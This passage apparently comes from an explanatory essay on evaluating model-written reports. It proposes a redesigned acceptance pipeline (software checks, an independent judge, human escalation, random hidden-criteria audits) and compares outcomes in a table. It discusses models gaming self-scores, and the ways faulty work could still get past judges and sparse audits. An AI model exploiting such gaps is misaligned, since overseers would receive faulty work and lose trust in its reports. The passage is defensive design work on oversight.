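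The commitment to rely less on the score also has to be visible. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (2024) finds that when borrowers can observe a limit on how much manipulable data a lender uses, the lender gains by setting one, but when they can't, it tends to use all the data. For a model in training, this means that the reward itself must depend less on the score, and telling the model that the score hardly matters would not be enough.

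### The report pipeline, redesigned

With these changes, the pipeline from the running example could work as follows:

1. The model drafts the report, lists any faults it can find and corrects them before submitting.
2. Software checks the figures against the database and confirms that the cited sources exist. No judge can override a failure.
3. A judge from another model family, with access to the database but not to the drafting conversation, scores the report. The owner has set its threshold using labelled outputs from this same loop, and the model learns only whether the report passed.
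4. After three rejections, the task goes to a person.
5. Reviewers apply hidden criteria to a random 5% of accepted reports, or 10% if the self-score was below 8. They also check some rejected reports.
6. Developers choose prompts by their audit results, not their pass rates, and set the threshold again after any change to the model or prompt.

The next table compares outcomes for 1,000 tasks, half of which the model can do. The old pipeline is the earlier mixed case with ten attempts. Its 10% false acceptance rate is a generous assumption for a self-score. The new gate uses the three-attempt threshold from the first table in this section, and the comparison leaves out any benefit from the extra evidence the gate receives.

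| | Old pipeline | Redesigned pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Good reports delivered | 486 | 448 |
| Faulty reports delivered | 339 | 27 |
| Precision of accepted work | 59% | 94% |
| Tasks left for people | 175 | 525 |

The redesign delivers 312 fewer faulty reports, but it also delivers 38 fewer good ones and triples the number of tasks people must handle. Most of those tasks are ones the model could never have done, and the old pipeline often delivered faulty work for them. Better evidence at the acceptance gate would recover some of the lost good reports.

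A report can still have correct figures and real sources but draw a weak conclusion that the model, the judge and the reviewers all find convincing. The database may also be wrong. If developers keep choosing prompts by audit results, the hidden criteria will slowly become targets as well. Auditing 5% to 10% of accepted reports means reading about 24 to 48 for every 1,000 tasks, of which perhaps one to three would be faulty. It could therefore take months to notice that the share of faulty work had doubled.
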